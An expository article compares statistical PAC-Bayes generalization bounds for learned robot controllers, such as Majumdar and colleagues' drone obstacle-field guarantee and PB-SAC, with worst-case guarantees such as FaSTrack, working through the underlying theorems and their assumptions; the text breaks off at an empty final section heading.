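# Generalization bounds for learned robot controllers compared with other safety guarantees

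## What does a safety guarantee for a robot controller consist of?

A safety guarantee for a robot controller is a mathematical statement that limits how often the robot can fail, or rules failure out, as long as certain conditions hold. Such guarantees have become more pressing with the use of machine learning, because a controller that does well in every situation in its training data may still fail in a new one. Control engineers traditionally derive guarantees from equations for the robot's motion and limits on the forces that disturb it. Since about 2018, some researchers have instead used statistical learning theory to derive guarantees from a sample of the situations in which the robot has to work.

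Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) ask, in *PAC-Bayes Control*, how likely a drone is to get through its next obstacle field after flying through a thousand different ones without a collision. The thousand successes alone do not answer this, because training may have fitted the controller to peculiarities of those particular fields (overfitting), or the next field may come from a different kind of environment.

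### The drone and its obstacle fields

The drone in their experiments was a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram cross between a quadcopter and a small fixed-wing plane. It flew at 2 metres per second for five seconds through a netted area, 7 metres by 18, with large cylinders as obstacles. The Swing has no obstacle sensor, so a computer on the ground used a motion-capture system to work out the distances to the nearest obstacles along 40 directions. It did this ten times a second, each time sending the drone a steering command. The rule that turns sensor readings into commands is called the *policy*. The Swing's policy was a weighted sum of inverse distances that steers the drone away from nearby obstacles. In many other robots, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images.

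The *environment* is everything outside the policy that affects a trial. For the Swing, this is mainly the positions and widths of the cylinders. Outdoors it would include gusts of wind, and for a robot arm, the object to grasp. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in one environment, and the *cost* is a number from 0 to 1 that scores the rollout. Majumdar and colleagues gave the Swing a cost of 0 if it avoided the cylinders and the net and landed safely, and a cost of 1 otherwise. When every cost is 0 or 1, the average cost over many rollouts is the failure rate.

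A statistical guarantee also needs an account of where environments come from. Suppose a fixed process produces obstacle fields, such as a program that scatters a random number of cylinders over a floor, and call the resulting probability distribution D. The researchers don't need to be able to write D down, but they do need a sample from it that is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), which means that every field comes from D and no field influences the choice of another. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder outdoors. A team that collects a thousand fields by flying up and down one orchard gets far less information than a thousand independent fields would provide, because neighbouring rows look alike. A similar problem can arise within a single trip. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*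 that engineers train a vision system on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, while a vehicle on any one trip will probably meet only one kind of weather.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution that supplied the sample and the one that the robot meets in use. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision system trained on daytime images. The shift can also be gradual, as when worn actuators make a learned model of the drone's motion inaccurate. The Swing also met some shift, because its thousand training fields were simulated, while the tests in the netted area used real fields and a real drone. The simulator moved the drone according to a simplified model with two constants that the researchers had fitted to measured flights.

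### A quantity, a range of cases and a set of conditions

Every safety guarantee bounds some quantity, over some range of cases, under some conditions. All three need to be stated, because two guarantees that sound alike may differ in any of them.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the highest level, the robot satisfies its constraints at every moment. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with at least a chosen probability. At the lowest, the designer only discourages violations or limits their expected total. The paper's formula for the middle level applies to each time step separately, so the probability that a whole flight is safe can be much lower. The Swing receives 50 commands in a five-second flight. If each of the 50 steps were safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole flight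 would be safe with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

A limit on the expected total does not determine how violations are spread across flights. A drone could average a tenth of a second per flight in the danger zone by straying there briefly on every flight, or by spending all five seconds there on one flight in fifty. For this reason, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier training method to limit the probability of any violation during a whole flight as well as the expected total.

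Safety guarantees differ in the range of cases they cover, mainly in whether they make a universal claim or a claim about an average. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes, for uncertain systems, between safety that must hold for all admissible disturbances and safety that must hold only in probability or in expectation. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proof that no failure occurs for any state, disturbance or environment in a stated set. A *statistical guarantee* bounds an average cost or a failure probability, with a stated confidence over the sampled data.

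*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) provides the kind of worst-case guarantee that would suit the Swing. Before any flight, a computer calculates the greatest distance the drone can stray from a planned path because of wind and its own slow response, together with a controller that keeps it within that distance. In flight, the planner treats each obstacle as wider by this margin. The obstacles need not be known beforehand, since the drone can sense them as it flies. Chen and colleagues did not apply the method to the Swing, so the right-hand column below gives the form of the guarantee without figures. The left-hand column gives Majumdar and colleagues' result.

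| | Statistical guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| In words | With 99% confidence, the drone crosses at least 88.6% of new fields on average | The drone never strays more than a distance b from its planned path, whatever the wind does within its limits |
| In symbols | Pr(R ≤ 0.114) ≥ 0.99 | ‖x(t) − p(t)‖ ≤ b for every time t and every wind w with values in W |
| Quantity | R, the mean of the cost C(π, E) | Distance between the actual position x and the planned position p |
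| Cases | An average over fields E from the distribution D | Every wind pattern in the set W, at every moment |
| Conditions | An i.i.d. sample of 1,000 fields from D; new fields also from D; a way to compute the cost in each sampled field | A correct model of the drone's motion; wind that stays in W; detection of obstacles in time; planned paths that clear the widened obstacles |

In the left-hand column, π stands for the policy. Strictly, Majumdar and colleagues trained a probability distribution over 100 candidate policies. The drone picks one at random from that distribution, and R averages over that choice too.

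Neither guarantee implies the other. The statistical one allows up to 114 crashes in every thousand new fields and doesn't identify where they will happen. The worst-case one allows none, but it holds only while the wind stays within W. *Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions* (2024) reports a quadrotor simulation in which FaSTrack had no collisions when there was no disturbance. When gusts that FaSTrack had not allowed for pushed the drone as it passed an obstacle, the drone collided in 85% of trials, and in 89% when the disturbance also acted on its velocity in the most harmful way. FaSTrack's guarantee set no limit on the damage once its condition had failed. The gusts were timed to do damage, and a modified method that allows for replanning had no collisions in any of the tests.

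The statistical guarantee has its own weak point, the simulator. Its mathematics requires only the cost of each rollout, not equations for the robot, and Majumdar and colleagues note that a team could measure those costs on the real robot, at least in tasks such as grasping where a failure does little harm. For the Swing, they used simulated rollouts. The 88.6% figure therefore strictly applies to a simulated drone in simulated fields, and it carries over to the real drone only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. In the hardware trials, the Swing crossed 18 of 20 fields. This result is consistent with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

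### The two probabilities in a statistical guarantee

"99% confident that the drone crosses at least 88% of new fields" contains two probabilities. The 88% is a lower bound on the drone's chance of crossing a new field drawn from D. The 99% is the chance that the thousand training fields represented D well enough for that bound to hold.

If a hundred laboratories each drew their own thousand fields from D, trained their own drone and computed a limit on its failure rate, on average at most one would get a false limit, because the fields it drew happened to be unusually easy. A laboratory with a false limit could not tell from its own data. The other laboratories' drones would still crash sometimes, but at a rate no higher than their limits. The permitted chance of a misleading sample is the *confidence parameter*, δ, which is 0.01 for the Swing.

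Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two probabilities with the phrase "probably approximately correct", the PAC of PAC-Bayes. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the risk ε that remains in a new environment. In their notation one probability sits inside the other:

Pr[ S(B) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

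Here S(B) is the probability that a new environment is one where the policy performs at level B or better. The threshold B is a third number, needed when chance also affects the outcome within a single environment. In wind, for example, the Swing might cross a field on one attempt and hit a cylinder in the same field on the next. A guarantee of this form could be that, with 99% confidence, the drone will cross at least 95 times in 100 on at least 90% of new fields.

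The drone risks crashing on every flight, whereas the researchers risk getting a misleading sample only once, when they draw it. If the sample is misleading, the limit is false for every later flight and for every other drone that uses the same policy. With the same policy and data, a smaller δ lowers the success rate that the researchers can guarantee but doesn't make the drone any safer.

When training repeatedly draws fresh data, the risks of misleading samples add up. Mestres and colleagues limit safety violations throughout training, in which the policy is updated K times using new rollouts each time. Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the probability of a misleading sample allowed for each update. For 99% overall confidence across a hundred updates, δ̄ must be 0.0001. Their notation can mislead, because they use plain δ for a failure rate, the share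 of flights that may leave the safe region.

Popular accounts tend to leave out one of the two numbers. Princeton Engineering's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory* (2020) reports a "guaranteed success rate" of 88.4% for the Swing, slightly below the paper's figure, and leaves out the 99%.

### Which assumptions are restrictive?

Majumdar and colleagues wrote that existing methods either gave no guarantee for new environments or gave one "only under very restrictive assumptions". Majumdar repeated the claim almost word for word in a later workshop talk, *Generalization Theory for Robot Learning*. The criticism applied mainly to planners that assume an emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping or circling, is always available, and to planners that assume obstacles are far enough apart.

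For wide spacing, the 2020 paper cites Majumdar's own earlier work, *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2016). Majumdar and Tedrake computed in advance, for each of a small plane's manoeuvres, a "funnel" of positions that the plane cannot leave while disturbances stay within set limits. In flight, the plane strings together manoeuvres whose funnels miss the obstacles. They demonstrated this on a real aircraft at about 12 miles per hour. However, if the obstacles are dense enough, no funnel fits between them, and for their quadrotor model they could guarantee collision-free flight only in certain environments. The 2020 paper objects that real surroundings rarely meet such spacing conditions, and that the corresponding condition for a task like grasping is unclear.

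The objection is fair for a drone in a wood, but Alec Farid, one of the three authors, told Princeton Engineering that the statistical method also requires "a lot of special assumptions", including one about how similar the new environments are to the training ones. Sinha and colleagues argue that provable safety is virtually unattainable for autonomous systems without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components.

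The word "assumption" does not always refer to the same thing. Mestres and colleagues criticize restrictive assumptions, by which they mean the requirement that estimates made from rollouts be unbiased (right on average), which common training algorithms do not meet. They relax that requirement but acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a small drone still break some of the remaining assumptions.

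Whether an assumption is restrictive therefore depends on the robot and its use. Assuming that the robot can stop is hardly restrictive for a slow warehouse cart, which nearly always can, but it rules out a fixed-wing plane, which cannot stop in flight. Assuming independent draws from one distribution is reasonable for parts that reach a sorting arm from a well-mixed bin, but not for the streets a delivery drone will encounter when its owner expands to another city.

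### Scope, tightness and required conditions

These guarantees can be compared on three points. The first is *scope*, meaning the quantity and the range of cases that a guarantee covers. A claim about every wind in a set covers a wider range of cases than a claim about the average wind from that set. But the worst-case guarantee for the drone covers only the drone's distance from a path, while the statistical one covers the whole task, including landing.

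*Tightness* is how close the guaranteed figure is to the true one. If a drone actually crosses 90% of new fields and the guaranteed figure is 88.6%, better mathematics can raise the guarantee by at most 1.4 percentage points, and any further gain has to come from a better policy. Majumdar told Princeton Engineering that his group's guarantees ran from about 80% to 95%, depending on the task, and that even 95% "probably isn't good enough" for a drone in a real environment. A worst-case guarantee that is not tight makes the robot needlessly cautious. If the margin b is larger than necessary, the planner rejects gaps that the drone could safely fly through.

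*Required conditions* are what must be true of the robot, its surroundings and the data for a guarantee to hold. Brunke and colleagues observe that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement, and Schoellig and colleagues' survey of methods largely supports this. Some of the methods they list assume a known structure for the robot's motion and known limits on the errors, and can guarantee safety under every admissible disturbance. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, needs little more than a reward to maximise and a list of possible states and actions, and it carries no guarantee of its own. Generalization bounds, the statistical guarantees that Majumdar and colleagues use, require almost as little of the robot, but they do place conditions on the data. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for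 Robot Learning* (2026), a review that notes the growing use of these bounds in robotics, treats how the data arose as central to whether such a guarantee means anything.

Some conditions are also easier for an operator to check than others. With a wind gauge, the operator can see when the wind exceeds the limit in a worst-case guarantee and keep the drone on the ground. The operator will find it much harder to tell whether today's obstacle fields come from the same distribution as the original thousand. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues considered how to reliably detect harmful shifts during operation, without an i.i.d. assumption, a largely open problem.

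## How does a PAC-Bayes bound certify a policy in environments it has never seen?

Much like the drone, a program that labels photographs learns from a fixed sample and then has to do well on cases outside it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have been proving PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error rate of such a program on new photographs. Majumdar and colleagues showed that learning a policy from a sample of environments has the same mathematical form, so the existing theorems apply to robots without a new proof.

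### The environment as input and the rollout as prediction

In *supervised learning*, a rule h takes an input z, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the label "cat". A loss then scores the prediction, with 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Each of these parts has a counterpart in the robot's problem:

| Supervised learning | Learning a policy |
|---|---|
| Input z: a photograph | Environment E: an obstacle field |
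| Rule h: from photograph to label | Rollout function: from obstacle field to trajectory, under policy π |
| Prediction: the label | The states and commands of one rollout |
| Loss: 1 for a wrong label | Cost C(π, E): 1 for a collision |
| Error rate on new photographs | Failure rate in new obstacle fields |

A policy maps sensor readings to commands many times in each rollout, and every command affects the next reading. But for a given policy, robot and starting position, the obstacle field determines everything that follows. The whole rollout is therefore a single function that takes in an obstacle field and returns a trajectory. The theorems place no conditions on how that function works internally, so it may involve a camera, a neural network and complicated aerodynamics.

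Treating the whole rollout as one prediction also means that only the environments have to be independent of each other. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* points out that a robot's successive observations are heavily correlated, because each movement limits where the robot can be next. Such data violate the independence assumption behind most learning algorithms, but correlation within a rollout does not invalidate the PAC-Bayes bound. The drawback is a smaller sample, because a thousand rollouts of 100 time steps contain 100,000 observations but count as 1,000 data points.

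Chance can also affect a rollout within a given environment, for example through sensor noise. Majumdar and colleagues treat this noise as extra policy parameters whose distribution training cannot change. The theorem still applies if the team can simulate the noise and it is independent of the choice of policy.

### The price of choosing a policy after seeing the data

Suppose that a team picks one policy π before it samples any environments. Its N training costs are then independent draws with mean R(π), the true failure rate, and the observed average R̂(π) is unlikely to be far from that mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives with probability at least 1 − δ:

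R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

For a thousand environments and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048. This reasoning fails for a policy trained on those environments, because training selects the policy that performs best on them, and some of that success may be luck.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts with the simplest remedy, the union bound. If there are M candidate policies, the chance that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is at most M times the chance for a single policy. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) makes the inequality hold for all M policies at once, including whichever one training selects. With 50 candidates, the margin grows from 0.048 to 0.065.

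A neural network has infinitely many possible settings of its weights, so ln M is infinite and the union bound is useless. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with a quantity that can be finite, but they apply to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The team chooses one distribution, the *prior* P₀, before it sees the training environments, and a second, the *posterior* P, afterward. The robot then draws its policy at random from P.

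The *KL divergence* measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite set of policies it is

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(π) ln( P(π) / P₀(π) )

The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the prior is uniform over 50 policies and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9, which matches the ln M term in the union bound for M = 50 policies. If the posterior spreads its weight evenly over ten of the 50, the divergence falls to ln 5, or about 1.6. If the posterior gives any weight to a policy that had probability zero under the prior, the divergence is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

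The terms "prior" and "posterior" are slightly misleading here. In Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses a belief and Bayes' rule determines the posterior, but in a PAC-Bayes bound the posterior can be any distribution. The bound holds even if the prior is a bad guess, which only weakens the guarantee.

### The bound in two forms

Write R̂(P) for the average cost in the training environments and R(P) for the average cost in new ones, where both also average over policies drawn from P. The theorem compares these two numbers with a small version of the KL divergence, for two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q:

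kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

Majumdar and colleagues use a version of the theorem due to Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of environments, every posterior P satisfies

kl( R̂(P) ‖ R(P) ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N

R(P) is the only unknown in the inequality, which rules out values too far from R̂(P). The largest value it allows is the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the *KL-inverse form* of the bound. A computer finds it by raising q from R̂(P) until kl(R̂(P)‖q) reaches the right-hand side.

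The *square-root form* is easier to read. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², and substituting this gives

R(P) ≤ R̂(P) + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / 2N )

The first term on the right improves the bound for policies that did well in training. The KL term loosens the bound as the posterior moves away from the prior, which limits how closely training can fit the policy to the particular sample. The confidence parameter has little effect, since going from 99% to 99.9% confidence adds only ln 10, or 2.3, to the sum in brackets. Dividing by N makes the margin shrink as the sample grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The 2√N inside the logarithm comes from the proof and adds 4.1 for a thousand environments. Earlier versions had 2N in its place, and Maurer roughly halved the amount this adds.

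The square-root form is never smaller than the KL inverse, and it is much larger when failures are rare. This is because it treats all costs as equally noisy, although the average cost varies far less for a policy that fails 1% of the time than for one that fails half the time. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train the policy with the square-root form, an explicit formula that an optimizer can handle, and use the KL inverse to calculate the guarantee they report.

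### Why one sample can cover every posterior

The theorem holds for whichever posterior the team picks, even though the posterior depends on the sample. Maurer's proof is short, and the version below puts one step earlier than he does to make clear where the posterior enters.

For a single policy π, the quantity exp( N · kl(R̂(π)‖R(π)) ) is 1 when the failure rate in the sample equals the true failure rate, and it grows very quickly as the two rates move apart. Maurer shows that the average of this quantity over all possible samples is at most 2√N, whatever the true failure rate. For a thousand environments, this limit is about 63.

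Let W be the average of the same quantity over all the policies, weighted by the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the averages over policies and samples can be taken in either order, and the mean of W over samples is also at most 63. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with a mean of at most 63 can exceed a hundred times that value in no more than 1% of samples. So W is below about 6,300 with 99% confidence, and the argument so far has not used the posterior.

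Suppose that the sample is one of the 99%, and that the team puts all its weight on one of 50 policies with equal prior probability. That policy contributes one fiftieth of its own value to W. Its value therefore cannot exceed 50 times W, and taking logarithms gives

N · kl(R̂(π)‖R(π)) ≤ ln 50 + ln(2√N/δ)

This is the theorem for a posterior concentrated on one policy. It holds for all 50 policies at once because they share the same W. For a general posterior, the change-of-measure inequality replaces the step from W to a single policy. By this inequality, the average of any function f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P₀. Finally, because kl is convex, the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the divergences.

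The team can therefore try as many posteriors as it likes, with any training method, and quote the bound for the best one without reducing the stated confidence. The prior, however, must not depend on the sample, because W could then be large for far more than 1% of samples.

### Fifty policies and a thousand obstacle fields

Majumdar and colleagues tested the finite version on a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. Like the Swing, it steers by a weighted sum of inverse distances, here along 20 directions. Two parameters determine the weights, and combining five values of one with ten values of the other gives 50 policies. A collision within 100 time steps counts as a loss of 1.

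Suppose that one of these policies collides in 80 of 1,000 training fields, that the prior is uniform, that δ is 0.01 and that the posterior puts all its weight on this policy. The sum in brackets is

ln 50 + ln(2√1000 / 0.01) = 3.91 + 8.75 = 12.66

In the square-root form, the margin is √(12.66/2000), or 0.080, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.08 + 0.080 = 0.160. For the KL inverse, the right-hand side is 12.66/1000, or 0.0127, and the largest q for which kl(0.08‖q) does not exceed it is 0.130. With the same data, the square-root form guarantees a success rate of at least 84%, and the KL inverse guarantees at least 87%. The table adds two variations on the example.

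| Posterior and training cost | Square-root form | KL inverse |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one policy, cost 0.08 | 0.160 | 0.130 |
| Equal weight on ten policies, average cost 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| All weight on one policy, cost 0 | 0.080 | 0.013 |

The second row shows why an optimizer may select a mixture over the single best policy. Spreading the weight over ten policies lowers the square-root margin by 0.0076, which improves the bound as long as their average training cost is below 0.0876. The third row shows how much the KL inverse improves the bound when the policy never fails in training.

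A larger sample helps more than either change to the posterior. With 10,000 fields and the original posterior, the KL inverse falls from 0.130 to 0.095.

For a single policy chosen from a short list, the union bound is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. Its square-root form gives 0.145, against 0.160 for PAC-Bayes, because it has no 2√N term. PAC-Bayes bounds are worth using when the posterior is a mixture, or when there are too many policies to list.

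### How an optimizer finds a good posterior

Majumdar and colleagues first simulate each of 50 policies in every training field and record the costs in a table. At about 0.01 seconds per simulation, this takes a little over eight minutes for a thousand fields on one processor. The only remaining unknowns are the 50 probabilities.

If the aim were only to minimise training cost, the answer would be to put all the weight on the best policy. The square root of the KL term makes the problem harder, because it is not convex, and an optimizer could stop at a solution that is only locally best. Majumdar and colleagues get round this by first fixing the size of the margin, λ. They then look for the lowest average training cost among distributions that satisfy

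KL(P‖P₀) ≤ 2Nλ² − ln(2√N/δ)

This is a convex problem called a relative entropy program, which standard software solved in about 0.05 seconds for a sample of 100 fields. Solving it for a hundred values of λ between 0 and 1 and keeping the best result gives the global optimum, up to the spacing of the values. In the example with a thousand fields, no distribution satisfies the condition when λ is below 0.066 and all of them do when it is above 0.080, so only the values in between matter. The solution multiplies each policy's prior probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the policy's training cost.

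A neural network needs a different method. Here the prior and posterior are Gaussian distributions over the weights, with a separate mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ for each weight. The KL divergence then has an exact formula:

KL(P‖P₀) = ½ Σ [ sᵢ/s₀ᵢ + (μᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)²/s₀ᵢ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/s₀ᵢ) ]

Moving one weight's mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence, and narrowing its variance to a tenth of the prior value adds 0.7. Narrowing the variances of 10,000 weights this way would produce a divergence of about 7,000. With only a thousand environments, the margin would then exceed 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Training must therefore leave most weights close to their prior distributions, or the team must learn only a small part of the network. In a robot-arm experiment, Majumdar and colleagues kept a large image-processing network fixed and learned distributions only for the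 layers that follow it. Other researchers had trained the fixed part on ordinary photographs, so it did not depend on the sample of objects to grasp.

Gradient descent improves the means and variances in small steps, but it cannot work directly with a cost of 0 or 1. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't turn a collision into a success, so the slope of the cost is zero almost everywhere. During training, Majumdar and colleagues therefore replace the collision cost with a smooth substitute, the negative of the vehicle's smallest distance to any obstacle, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the computer draws one random set of weights from the current posterior, simulates the policy with those weights in all training environments, estimates how the substitute cost plus the square-root margin would change with each mean and variance, and adjusts them to reduce that sum.

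The final guarantee uses the original 0-or-1 costs, not the stand-in cost. After training, the computer draws L sets of weights from the posterior and measures their costs in all N training environments. Since L is finite, the average is only an estimate of R̂(P), so a second inequality adds a safety margin that can fail with probability δ′. The overall guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. For the simulated vehicle, L was 30,000, δ was 0.009 and δ′ was 0.001, which keeps the overall confidence at 99%. With these settings, the margin would raise an estimate of 0.08 to about 0.086. Measuring the costs in 100 training environments would take three million rollouts, or about eight hours on one processor at 0.01 seconds per rollout.

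Poor optimization cannot make the guarantee false. If gradient descent stops early or the surrogate is badly chosen, the resulting posterior has a high training cost or a large divergence from the prior, either of which raises the bound.

### What the bound requires

Each condition of the theorem has a particular role in the argument, and each can fail in practice.

| Condition | Role in the argument | Example of failure |
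|---|---|---|
| Training environments are i.i.d. draws from D, and new ones also come from D | Limits the chance of a misleading sample | All training fields come from one orchard |
| Cost lies between 0 and 1 | Keeps one rare environment from dominating the average | The cost is repair expenses, with no upper limit |
| The team can compute the cost of any policy in every training environment | Supplies R̂(P) | The simulator misses collisions that would occur in reality |
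| The prior does not depend on the training environments | Allows the two averages in the proof to change places | An engineer adjusts the prior after watching training rollouts |
| The robot draws its policy from P | Matches the quantity that the theorem limits | The team installs the mean weights instead |

Engineers can easily break the condition on the prior by accident, since they naturally start from a controller that already works. The bound still holds if they developed that controller on environments not used to calculate it. A team with 2,000 fields could use half of them to find a good prior and the other half to calculate the bound. It could also prepare ten priors in advance and assign each a tenth of δ, which adds ln 10 to the sum in brackets.

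The policy is drawn at random from P, and the theorem of Majumdar and colleagues bounds the average risk over such draws. Alquier distinguishes this average from the risk of a single draw. Suppose a manufacturer draws a policy once for each drone it sells, and the guaranteed bound is 0.13. The bound applies to the average failure rate over the fleet. An individual drone may fail more often, although the probability of drawing a policy with a failure rate of 0.26 or more is at most one half.

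Averaging the policies' commands instead of drawing one policy does not solve the problem. If one policy passes a cylinder on the left and another passes it on the right, both succeed, but the average of their commands may steer the robot straight into it.

The theorem is attractive for robots with cameras and neural networks because it doesn't require equations of motion, a description of D, or a formula for how a camera image depends on the surroundings. Majumdar and colleagues also extend the bound to new environments from a different distribution, provided that the team can put a limit on how much that distribution differs from D.

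The bound also doesn't show whether a better policy exists. Alquier notes that with a certified error rate of 0.12, more data might lower the rate, or 0.12 might already be the best this set of predictors can do.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning within one task

Researchers usually model a reinforcement-learning agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states and actions with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. Most statistical guarantees in this field concern learning within one such process. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results on how many practice episodes an agent needs before its policy is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible one. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes grows as SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

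A guarantee of this kind compares the policy, after it has practiced a task, with the best policy for that task. Majumdar and colleagues instead bound the policy's failure rate in an environment where the robot has not practiced.

Fard and Pineau (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds for learning from a fixed batch of data in a process with finitely many states. Their prior is a distribution over models of the task or over *value functions*, which give the reward an agent can expect from each state and action. The aim was to decide how far to trust earlier knowledge. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid of puddles, with a prior from a map that it already knew. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy:

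| Map | Data alone | Full trust in the prior | Choice guided by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the known map | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Very different | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.22 |

The bound thus helped the agent use a good prior and ignore a bad one, but only after the agent had collected 20 samples for every state and action on the new map. It did not provide a usable certificate. Fard and Pineau used an "optimistic" value for one of its constants. With that many samples, a grid of that size, a discount factor of 0.9 and values confined to a range of 1, the theorem's margin would exceed 5 even if the posterior equalled the prior.

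*PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) extended the approach to continuous states and to data in which each observation depends on the one before. It replaced the assumption of independence with a mixing condition, which requires the influence of past observations to fade quickly enough. In a test with a simulated car on a hill, the method again relied on the prior when the new task was similar and gave it little weight when the rewards had changed. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described the PAC-Bayes work in this field as mainly theoretical, with few experiments.

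One obstacle was the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (ICML 2026), Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues calculate that the data needed for Fard and colleagues' bound grow as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, whereas the data needed for their own bound grow as 1/(1 − γ). At the common setting γ = 0.99, these factors are a hundred million and one hundred.

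### PB-SAC and the mixing time

Zitouni and colleagues built their bound into PB-SAC, a version of Soft Actor-Critic. In Soft Actor-Critic, one network (the actor) chooses actions, while others (the critics) estimate the rewards that will follow. Every 20,000 training steps, PB-SAC collects 100 new rollouts, adjusts a Gaussian posterior over the actor's weights, and calculates a lower limit on the average discounted reward, V(P). If V̂(P) is the estimate from T rollouts of H steps and each reward is at most R_max, the limit is

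V(P) ≥ V̂(P) − √( τ · R_max² (1 − γ²ᴴ) / (T(1 − γ²)) · [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ) ] )

The new quantity, τ, depends on the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the robot's state barely depends on where it started. A robot that settles into the same gait from any starting position has a short mixing time. The theorem requires τ to be finite, and the margin grows with its square root. With T = 100, H = 500, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and no divergence from the prior, the margin is about 12 times R_max for τ = 100 and 36 times for τ = 1,000. The largest possible discounted reward is about 99 times R_max, so whether the certificate is informative can depend on the choice of τ.

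τ is unknown, so PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that too low an estimate makes the certificate overconfident. To guard against this, they start with a high value, compare estimates from rewards with estimates from state features, and keep the largest estimate so far. They also ran PB-SAC with fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000 and found that the certificates remained meaningful even at the high end.

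These precautions make an underestimate less likely but cannot exclude one. The mixing time depends on the worst starting state, including states that none of the rollouts visited. If a simulated runner gets stuck on its back once in ten thousand rollouts, a hundred rollouts will probably show only smooth running and a short correlation time. The definition of τ also multiplies the mixing time by a factor of at least 4, so an estimate taken directly from a correlation curve would be too low. The stated 90% confidence does not cover errors in the estimate of τ. The certificate is therefore proven only if that estimate is high enough, which the data cannot confirm.

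PB-SAC also periodically shifts its prior towards the current posterior during training. This keeps the KL term small, but the bound is valid only if the prior does not depend on the data used to calculate it. Zitouni and colleagues state that the bound remains valid, and their pseudocode supports this for any single update. The algorithm sets the prior before it collects new rollouts, so the prior depends only on older data. It then splits the new rollouts, using one part to adjust the posterior and the other to calculate the bound. Reusing old rollouts to calculate the bound with the shifted prior would break the independence requirement.

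In this arrangement the posterior, too, is independent of the rollouts used for the bound. The KL term is then unnecessary, since a bound for a distribution fixed in advance would also hold and be tighter.

Each update's certificate has up to a 10% chance of being false because of a misleading sample, and these risks add up over a run. A million training steps include 50 updates, so the theorem gives no useful confidence that all 50 certificates are true together. Each certificate also applies to the posterior at the time of the update, while the actor runs on the posterior's mean weights and keeps changing until the next update.

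A less visible problem is how PB-SAC reuses rollouts. It generates them with the current mean policy, then reweights them to estimate how other policies from the posterior would have performed. Zitouni and colleagues prove that cutting off large weights is safe because it can only lower the estimated reward. However, their program rescales the weights to sum to 1, which can raise small weights as well as lower large ones. They state that rescaling is equally conservative, but their proof does not cover it.

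Even if τ were known exactly, PB-SAC's certificate would differ from the drone's guarantee. It covers new rollouts of the task on which the robot trained, and the four main test tasks involve simulated walking and running robots. An obstacle field could in principle be part of the robot's state, but the field stays the same throughout a rollout, so the state would always depend on where it started and the mixing time would be at least as long as the rollout. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this by counting each environment as one data point, which requires no mixing but needs a new, independent environment for every point.

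## How close do the bounds come to measured performance, and would plain testing do as well?

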